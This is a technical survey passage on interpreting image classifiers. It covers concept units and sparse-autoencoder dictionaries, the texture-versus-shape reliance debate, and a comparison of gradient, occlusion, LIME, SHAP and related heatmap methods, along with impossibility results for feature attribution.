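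The experiments are more informative about concepts spread over several units, because researchers can switch off a whole group. Removing four units left the network well above chance on ski resorts, whereas removing 20 nearly eliminated its ability to recognise them. But a group chosen for its effect on ski resorts may not be the one that represents snow or trees. Training can also spread information across more units. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, randomly disabling half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each training step. This lowered the network's accuracy by only 2%, but far fewer units in the layer matched a concept, and removing any one unit did less harm to the recognition of individual classes.

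A network can use a concept that no single unit matches. Suppose one unit's response *t* indicates trees and another's response *s* indicates snow. Two mixtures, 0.71*t* + 0.71*s* and 0.71*s* − 0.71*t*, could replace them. Neither mixture matches trees or snow alone, but the next layer can recover both concepts by adding the mixtures to get 1.42*s* and subtracting the second from the first to get 1.42*t*. Bau and colleagues did this with all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, using random mixtures that the next layer could undo exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, while the network's predictions stayed the same. Individual units are therefore better places to look for concepts than random directions, but not finding a tree unit does not show that the network ignores trees.

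### Concept dictionaries in newer vision models

More recent work, often on vision transformers, looks for concepts as directions in a layer's activations. Researchers find these directions by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations, as Gorton did for the curve detectors, and call the resulting set a dictionary. The method needs no list of labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a concept in the transformer DINOv2 that responds to barbers but not to their customers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) presents a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for the same model and reports that classification draws on "Elsewhere" concepts, which respond everywhere in an image except on the object. Network Dissection would miss this connection because the concept's mask would barely overlap the object's.

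If these directions belong to the vision model, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. Fel and colleagues tested this by pairing each direction from one run with a direction from another and averaging their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a standard autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. They then required every direction to lie close to a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres that summarised the activations). The average similarity rose to 0.93, and the directions still explained 89.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5% before.

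Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, showed that this comparison was unfair because the new autoencoders all started from the same dictionary, copied from the cluster centres, while the standard ones started from different random dictionaries. On DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, the average similarity was 0.57 for standard autoencoders with random starts and 0.76 for the new method. It was 0.93 for standard autoencoders that started from the shared cluster centres, so the agreement did not require the constraint. This experiment covered one class of image and one group of settings, but it means the original 0.93 is not good evidence that independent runs find the same concepts.

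In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) obtained more consistent results between runs by solving a separate optimisation problem for each input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder estimates the strength of every feature in a single step. Across two vision models and two language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84. In their largest dictionaries for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, about 9,000 of some 12,000 directions reappeared with a similarity above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. On artificial data where the researchers knew the true directions, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of them, although agreement does not prove that the directions are right.

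High average agreement between runs can hide poor agreement among the features that appear to matter most. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features in language models by how much damage removing them caused. In several models, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happened because a single direction dominated the activations and each autoencoder divided it up differently. Finding that a feature's removal has a large effect is therefore not enough to show that the feature is a stable part of the model.

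*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests how well a small set of these features reproduces a prediction. Its researchers trained autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers and named 6,600 features by hand. For each image, they worked backwards from the predicted class to find the most influential features in each layer, which together form a circuit. They measured faithfulness as

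(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

where *m* is the logit of the target class minus the average logit. Features outside the circuit stay at their median values. For example, if *m* is 10 with all the features, 2 with none and 9 with the circuit, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%.

Faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes on 1,500 images, was 94.1% for a standard vision transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Randomly chosen features scored 27–30%, and the best circuits made of single units scored 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%, respectively. The researchers counted any value above 100% as 100%, which hides cases where a circuit overshoots the model's logit. A circuit can also include an error term containing whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the named features may not account for the whole score.

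The same researchers used a circuit to look for a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the thing itself. In the circuit for a photograph of a freight car, the features for graffiti, containers and wheels all fed into a "freight car" feature. Switching off shortcut features like the graffiti one lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. It also improved the model's score for telling images of a class from images that showed only the shortcut, from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the ski resort experiment, this one tests whether the feature is named correctly as well as how important it is, because it uses images with graffiti but no freight car.

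## Texture, local shape and colour: what image classifiers rely on

A unit that matches trees might respond to a tree's outline, the texture of its leaves or the colour green, and Network Dissection would give it the same label in each case. Researchers have tried to separate these cues by changing the shape, texture or colour of images and recording how a network's predictions change. In the late 2010s, such experiments convinced many people that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. Researchers have since disputed this, partly because they measured something different.

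### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The texture for an animal was usually its skin or fur, and the texture for a man-made object was many of those objects side by side, such as bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

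They combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts one image until its texture statistics match those of another. The statistics come from the Gram matrix of a layer, whose entry for units *i* and *j* is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ,

where Fᵢₘ is unit *i*'s response at position *m*. For example, if two units respond with (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, 1) at three positions, the entry is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both units still gives 5. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

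This produced 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, but only 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people, told to ignore the shapes, still showed a substantial shape bias.

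Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks classify objects by local texture rather than global shape. They also showed that the networks' design does not force them to rely on texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

The score ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 classes, the networks chose the shape's class for only 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture's class for 21%, and some other class for about three-quarters.

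### Classifying from small patches

A network can do well on ImageNet without seeing any large shapes, which was another reason to think that classifiers rely on texture. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 whose receptive field covers only 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels of a 224×224 image. BagNet computes class logits for each patch and averages them over the image, ignoring where the patches are, so wheels would count as evidence for a bicycle even if they weren't attached to one.

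BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, it did so 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet.

This shows that small patches are enough for most of ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks use them in the same way. VGG-16 seems to use them similarly. Its logits correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet, and its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled by texture synthesis. Brendel and Bethge also compared the effects of masking separated patches one at a time with the effect of masking them all together. The separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect in BagNet, and they nearly did in VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more.

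A small patch can also contain more than texture. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks. It recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding their catch. Beaks and fingers are small shapes, and the cue-conflict experiment had no separate category for them.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict design:

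- The texture pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer need not be due to texture.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object with the texture, giving the texture category more of the image.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the second objection. The networks relied less on texture when it filled only the object's silhouette and the background was white, although the researchers considered these images harder to interpret.

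Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 50 images from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To remove global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as a beak or a wheel. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale.

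Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any image. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept, according to Burgert and colleagues.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
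| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Better training of the same design more than doubled the 28% figure. However, EfficientNet did badly despite an elaborate training recipe.

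The 28% figure depends partly on the scoring, which counted an answer only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. Taking the top answer instead raises the figure to 36%. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the edges onto unshuffled images. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7% with real shuffling, so the edges account for much of the loss but not all of it.

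### Preference and reliance

The two experiments can both be right because they measure different things. Cue conflict measures preference, which is the cue the network follows when two cues disagree, while suppression measures reliance, which is how much worse the network does on ordinary images when a cue is missing.

For example, suppose a network adds 3 to a class's logit for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. Given a cat with elephant skin, it scores "elephant" 3 and "cat" 2, so it answers "elephant". Given an ordinary cat, it scores "cat" 5 and "elephant" 0. If the texture is then removed, "cat" drops to 2 and "elephant" stays at 0, so the network still answers "cat". This network would show a complete texture bias in the first experiment and no reliance on texture in the second.

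Training can also make a network prefer shape when shape and texture conflict without making it noticeably more reliant on large shapes. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested a network trained on the repainted version of ImageNet, which gives networks a strong shape bias. Shuffling or rotating patches of the image reduced its accuracy much as it did for an ordinary network.

A network that prefers texture can still represent shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a transformer's activations could separate objects from their backgrounds, and that for most of the models they still worked when textures were replaced at random. The activations therefore contain shape information, but this does not establish how much a class score depends on it. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural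 networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that convolutional networks also represent both shape and texture, and that the texture bias arises mainly in the final classification step.

### How much of each cue to remove

Losses of accuracy are comparable only if the alterations are equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained in the altered images, on a scale where the original scores 1. The bilateral filter left texture at 0.52, whereas 6×6 shuffling left shape at 0.18. Accuracy may therefore have dropped further without local shape partly because the shuffling removed more.

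Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements of its detail at several scales, and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their measure of damage is

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original).

If an alteration lowers *J* from 2 to 1.5, for instance, the SDI is 0.25. Blurring suppressed texture, and a smooth warping of the image suppressed shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

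But Jiang and colleagues changed which alterations they used as well as matching their strength. Before any matching, in a preliminary test at one setting of each alteration, the five networks already kept an average of 68.3% of their accuracy under blurring and 72.3% under warping. Replacing shuffling with warping may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blurring also weakens outlines, and at that setting it lowered the two measures of shape to 0.79 and 0.57, so some of the accuracy lost under blurring may be due to changes in shape.

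Kim and colleagues showed networks one cue at a time, which avoided both conflict and removal. They made images of shape alone for ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, and of texture alone for ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. The score for each image was 1 divided by the rank the network gave the correct class, so second place scored 1/2. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined average score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This near-even balance depends on the choice of categories, since the shapes and textures came from different ones.

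Gram matrices, the statistics that define texture in the cue-conflict images, only partly match human categories of texture. De Paolis and colleagues took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped or scaly, and grouped them by their Gram matrices in 12 convolutional networks. Identifying one of 47 equally common kinds takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the best grouping provided about 2.7.

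Older convolutional networks depend heavily on detail a few dozen pixels across or smaller. Experimental results are more consistent about this scale than about whether the detail is texture or local shape, because that classification depends largely on how researchers remove the detail.

### Other images, other cues

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields. On ordinary photographs, local shape mattered most. The average ImageNet class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape, and 88% of the 1,000 classes depended more on local shape.

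Medical networks relied more on colour. Converting images to greyscale greatly reduced accuracy on most of the five datasets, which covered tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The X-rays were an exception because they were already grey. Removing texture moderately reduced accuracy on the tissue and blood images but had little effect on the skin and retinal ones. The retinal network was only 57.5% accurate on unaltered images, so it had less accuracy to lose. The test also does not show whether the colours a network relies on are signs of disease or shortcuts.

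Removing texture from aerial and satellite images substantially reduced accuracy on all five datasets, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns. Networks trained first on ImageNet relied more on shape. Compared with networks without this pretraining, they lost up to 7% more accuracy when shape was removed and up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed.

Relying more on shape can improve a classifier's performance on some images and worsen it on others. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filter weights were spaced further apart, which encourages it to use larger shapes. The altered network did better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%).

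### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap cannot separate cues that occupy the same place, such as a cat's outline, fur and colour. This is true even of BagNet's heatmaps, which are exact because the logit is the average of the evidence from the patches. Brendel and Bethge still had to look at the patches to learn that the evidence for a tench was fingers, and even the patches did not show how much of it came from the shape of the fingers and how much from the colour of the skin or the background.

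Some methods also show the scale of the details a classifier relies on. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into details of different sizes, and measures how the prediction changes when parts of each layer of detail are missing. In its example of an animal, details 2–4 pixels across contributed at the ear, but only the overall shape, at 4–8 pixels, contributed at the hind leg. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applied the method to a network that looks for solar panels in aerial photographs. An ordinary heatmap would have marked both a panel and a swimming pool as important, but the wavelet version also showed that the panel mattered at three scales and the pool only at 4–8 pixels.

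Scale narrows down the possible cues but doesn't show which one the network used, since a thin outline and a fine texture can both consist of details 2 pixels across. A more direct check is to alter the highlighted region, for example by turning it grey or smoothing its texture, and measure how far the logit falls. But few alterations remove one cue and leave the others intact, a difficulty that Burgert and Jiang and their colleagues also faced.

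## Eight heatmap methods compared as approximations of one network

Two heatmap methods can highlight different parts of the same photograph for the same prediction. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found a common structure behind many of these disagreements. Eight popular methods all approximate the network near one image with a linear function, called a surrogate, whose weights are the attributions. The methods differ in which altered versions of the image they use to compare the surrogate with the network, and in how they measure the quality of the match.

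### One formula

Let f(x) be the logit of the class in question for an image x, whose pixels have brightness x₁, x₂ and so on. The surrogate is g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, sometimes with an added constant. Han and colleagues define the best surrogate as

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)],

where ξ is a random change to the image, E is the average over such changes, and argmin picks the g that makes this average as small as possible. The distribution of ξ sets the neighbourhood. The loss, ℓ, measures how far g is from f on a changed image.

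The loss is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g in some methods and between their gradients in others. The gradient of a linear function is its list of weights, so the best weights under the gradient loss are the network's gradients averaged over the neighbourhood.

Some methods add noise to the image. The rest fade or delete parts of it, so they need a baseline, which is a reference input that represents missing information. A common baseline is a black image, with every pixel at 0.

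### Methods that add noise

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient itself:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. A program runs the image forward through the network to get the logit, then works backwards once to get every gradient. In the general formula, this corresponds to noise so faint that the neighbourhood has shrunk to the image itself.

Each pixel of a colour photograph has three gradients, for red, green and blue. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* kept only the largest absolute value of the three (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Without signs, the numbers are no longer the weights of a surrogate, because a pixel that lowers the logit looks the same as one that raises it.

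Gradients can change sharply between nearly identical images, which makes these heatmaps look speckled. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different noise to each, and averages their gradients:

aᵢ = E[∂f(x + ξ)/∂xᵢ], with ξ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

C-LIME uses the same noisy copies but needs only the network's outputs. It finds the weights w that minimise the average of (f(x + ξ) − w · ξ)². For normally distributed noise, the average of f(x + ξ)ξᵢ equals σ² times the average gradient (Stein's lemma), so the fitted weights match SmoothGrad's. The match holds on average, so the two heatmaps can differ with few copies. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, takes this as a sign that it matters little whether a method uses gradients or altered inputs. That is reasonable for methods that use the same neighbourhood,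 but most of the eight methods use different ones.

### Methods that fade or delete

Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

This estimates how much the pixel's present brightness adds to the logit, on the assumption that the gradient would stay the same all the way down to black. Integrated gradients drops that assumption. It fades the image in from a baseline x′ and averages the gradients along the way:

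aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The image changes from the baseline at α = 0 to the original at α = 1, and in practice a program averages the gradient over a few dozen values in between. With a black baseline, gradient × input is the limiting case in which α stays just below 1. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0 with a black baseline, even if the network recognises an eye by its dark pupil.

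Occlusion deletes one part of the image at a time and records how far the logit falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i set to the baseline).

A part is usually a patch, since deleting a single pixel rarely has much effect.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes several parts at once. It first divides the image into regions, often ones of similar colour. It then makes many copies with random regions deleted and runs the network on each. A list z records which regions a copy kept (1) and which it lost (0). Finally, LIME fits a linear function g(z) by minimising

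Σ π(z) (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where x_z is the altered copy. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the surrogate simple, for example by limiting how many regions can have a non-zero weight.

KernelSHAP makes a similar fit but chooses π(z) so that the result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. If an image has d regions and v(S) is the logit when only the regions in S remain, the Shapley value of region i is

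φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In plainer terms, someone could add the regions to a blank image one by one, in every possible order, and average how much the logit rises when region i appears. Fifty regions have more than 10¹⁵ subsets, so in practice programs work from a sample. KernelSHAP weights a copy that keeps k regions by

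π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on the blank image and the full one.

### Two functions with conflicting attributions

Two small functions show how far apart the methods can be. Both have two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a ReLU network can compute either of them:

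AND(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

When each input is 0 or 1, AND is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 if at least one is. The table gives each input's attribution at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The two inputs always get the same number because they are interchangeable.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the surrogate matches | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
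| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Noise with σ = 0.5 | Gradient | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| C-LIME | Noise with σ = 0.5 | Output | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | Very slight fading | Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Every stage of fading | Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | One input deleted | Change in output | 1 | 0 |
| LIME | Any inputs deleted; each deletion halves the weight | Output | 0.67 | 0.33 |
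| KernelSHAP | Any inputs deleted, with Shapley weights | Output | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both functions bend where the inputs sum to 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, where AND is rising and OR is flat, so their gradients with respect to each input are 1 and 0. Occlusion gives the same values, because deleting either input lowers AND from 1 to 0 but leaves OR at 1.

Integrated gradients also takes into account the path from (0, 0). AND stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises in the second half, while OR rises in the first half and then stays at 1. Each gradient is therefore 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The Shapley values come out the same for a similar reason. When the inputs switch on one at a time, AND rises with the second input and OR rises with the first, and each input comes first in half of the orders.

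Each method calculates its own quantity correctly. The gradient describes small changes at (1, 1), and occlusion describes the loss of one input while the other remains. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total rise from the baseline, which is 1 for both functions, between the inputs. Their attributions therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Any complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike has to give 0.5 to each, so it can't distinguish a network that needs both inputs from one for which either is enough.

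Occlusion does distinguish AND from OR, but its attributions add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. If a photograph shows two dogs and either alone would raise the "dog" logit to its maximum, occluding one dog at a time would suggest that neither matters.

A method's settings also affect its scores. As SmoothGrad's noise grows, its scores for AND and OR both approach 0.5. LIME's scores approach occlusion's if copies with few deletions get nearly all the weight, and they equal the Shapley values in this example if all copies get equal weight. Changing the baseline to mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), lowers the integrated gradients for OR from 0.5 to 0, because OR is already at its maximum there.

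The methods can disagree even when the network is linear. For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the point (0.5, 1), the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the function's weights, (3, 2). The other five give the weights multiplied by the inputs, (1.5, 2), which ranks x₂ above x₁ instead of below it. Han and colleagues recommend the noise-based methods for continuous inputs such as brightness, because an explanation of a linear model should recover that model. This is sensible for measuring how the logit responds to changes, but someone who wants to know how much of the logit came from each pixel has good reason to prefer (1.5, 2).

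Deletion also misses how the output changes between a part's presence and its absence. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so occlusion gives x no importance at x = 1, although the gradient there is about −3.1.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Two well-known methods do not fit the formula. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards from the logit in the usual way, except at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever a ReLU's input was negative, and guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. The resulting pictures are cleaner, but Wang and colleagues point out that they can't show negative influences on the output.

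For example, the network f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has gradient (1, −1) at (1, 1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). It would still give (1, 0) if the gradient for x₂ were −5, or if x₂ had no effect on the output. Because x₁ and x₂ are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative, removing the ReLUs leaves a network, f = x₁ − x₂, with the same output for every image. For that network, guided backpropagation gives (1, −1). An approximation of a function should depend only on what the function computes, but these attributions also depend on how the network is built.

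Grad-CAM does not start from pixels. It combines the response grids of the last convolutional layer. If Aₖ is the grid of unit k, the heatmap is

ReLU(Σₖ ωₖ Aₖ),

where ωₖ is the gradient of the logit with respect to unit k's responses, averaged over all positions in its grid. A program then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Suppose the grid has only four positions. A dog-head unit responds with 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. A grass unit responds with 0 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. If their average gradients are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is 1.5 and −0.5 in the top row and 0.25 and −0.5 in the bottom row. The ReLU replaces the two negative values, which are evidence against "dog", with zeros. The heatmap is therefore bright at the top left, faint at the bottom left and blank on the right.

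Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence in favour of a class. If the dog-head unit's gradients at the four positions were 2, −2, 0 and 0, its weight would be 0 and the unit would vanish from the heatmap, even though its strong response at the top left was raising the logit. The enlarged map can also look more precise than it is. A unit in the last layer may respond to most of the image, so a bright patch may not be caused by the pixels beneath it.

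Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation partly because, they write, such methods produce attributions independent of the model. Taken literally, this is too strong for Grad-CAM, because changing the grass unit's average gradient from −0.25 to 0.25 in the example would light up the right-hand side of the heatmap. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real heatmaps follow a network's weights.

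### No surrogate fits everywhere

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve against f over all possible inputs. However well a surrogate fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least d. To prove this, they find the input where the surrogate's error is largest and use the straight line from the original image to that input as the new neighbourhood.

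For AND, the gradient at (1, 1) gives the surrogate x₁ + x₂ − 1. This is exactly right wherever the inputs add up to at least 1, which is half of the square of possible inputs, but at (0, 0) it gives −1 when the true value is 0. The linear function with the smallest maximum error over the whole square is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25, which is never wrong by more than 0.25. Its weights of 0.5 happen to equal the integrated gradients and Shapley values. They summarize the whole square better than the gradient does, although the gradient is more accurate near (1, 1).

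The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may contain no image anyone cares about. But the theorem does show that a claim to have the best explanation is incomplete unless it specifies the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues note that, without a principled way to choose, practitioners faced with conflicting explanations fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference.

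Their experiments, on tables of numbers rather than images, suggest that the same problem affects comparisons between methods, because the choice of test partly determines which method does best. They explained the predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy, then altered the inputs that each method had ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they replaced these inputs with zero, the methods that fade or delete inputs did best. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

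### What an attribution cannot establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two common inferences from attributions are unsafe for methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP). The first is that a positive number means the logit would rise if the input rose, and the second is that a zero means the network ignores the input.

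A function of one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. A complete method must give this input an attribution of f(1) − f(0), however f behaves near 1. Let one function be f(x) = x, and let another be piecewise linear, rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falling through 1 at x = 1. Both get an attribution of 1, but the gradient at x = 1 distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second.

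The general theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear. A linear method, in this sense, is one that treats each input separately when the model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model that has both. Imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the network uses this watermark" and "it does not". The user's sensitivity is the chance of recognising a network that uses the watermark, and the specificity is the chance of recognising one that doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each. The theorem states that, in the worst case,

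specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no way of reading the attribution can be guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the region in question and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, as ReLU networks do.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so the researchers also looked at averages. For a family of very simple one-input polynomials, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them of small images. For a sample of pixels, they checked whether raising a pixel's brightness would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. On the image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on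 some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because those networks were simpler.

The image result is less damning than it sounds, because the experiment tested one pixel at a time, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, whereas people read heatmaps by region. The theorem does extend to groups of inputs, so region-level readings may also fail, but the experiment does not show how often they do.

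Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering the question directly by running the network on many altered inputs. Suppose a network's output never changes by more than its input does, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in brightness can move the output by more than 1%. For a single pixel, five random trials are enough to detect such sensitivity with 92% probability. For a watermark of ten pixels, it takes about 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions.

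### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user can learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the functions that the model could be, given what the user knows about it. The prediction rules out those that give a different output for this input, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it narrows what the model could do on other inputs, meaning that for some possible samples of those inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of outputs than before the explanation.

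By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable. Someone could change the function in a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there, without affecting its output on any finite sample of other inputs. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient swings between −4 and 6. Knowing that the gradient stays below some limit doesn't help. The gradient becomes informative only if the user also knows that it can't change too quickly between nearby inputs.

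The results for SHAP are similar. It is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, but informative when the depth is limited. For both methods, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable for small enough changes, because "small enough" can mean a region so tiny that it contains no other image.

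Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. They do note a suggestive parallel in image networks, where the gradients of ordinary networks tend to be noisy, but people can often make sense of the gradients of networks trained to resist small changes to their input. Their standard is stricter than everyday use requires, because it counts only functions that an explanation rules out with certainty. They say uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data.

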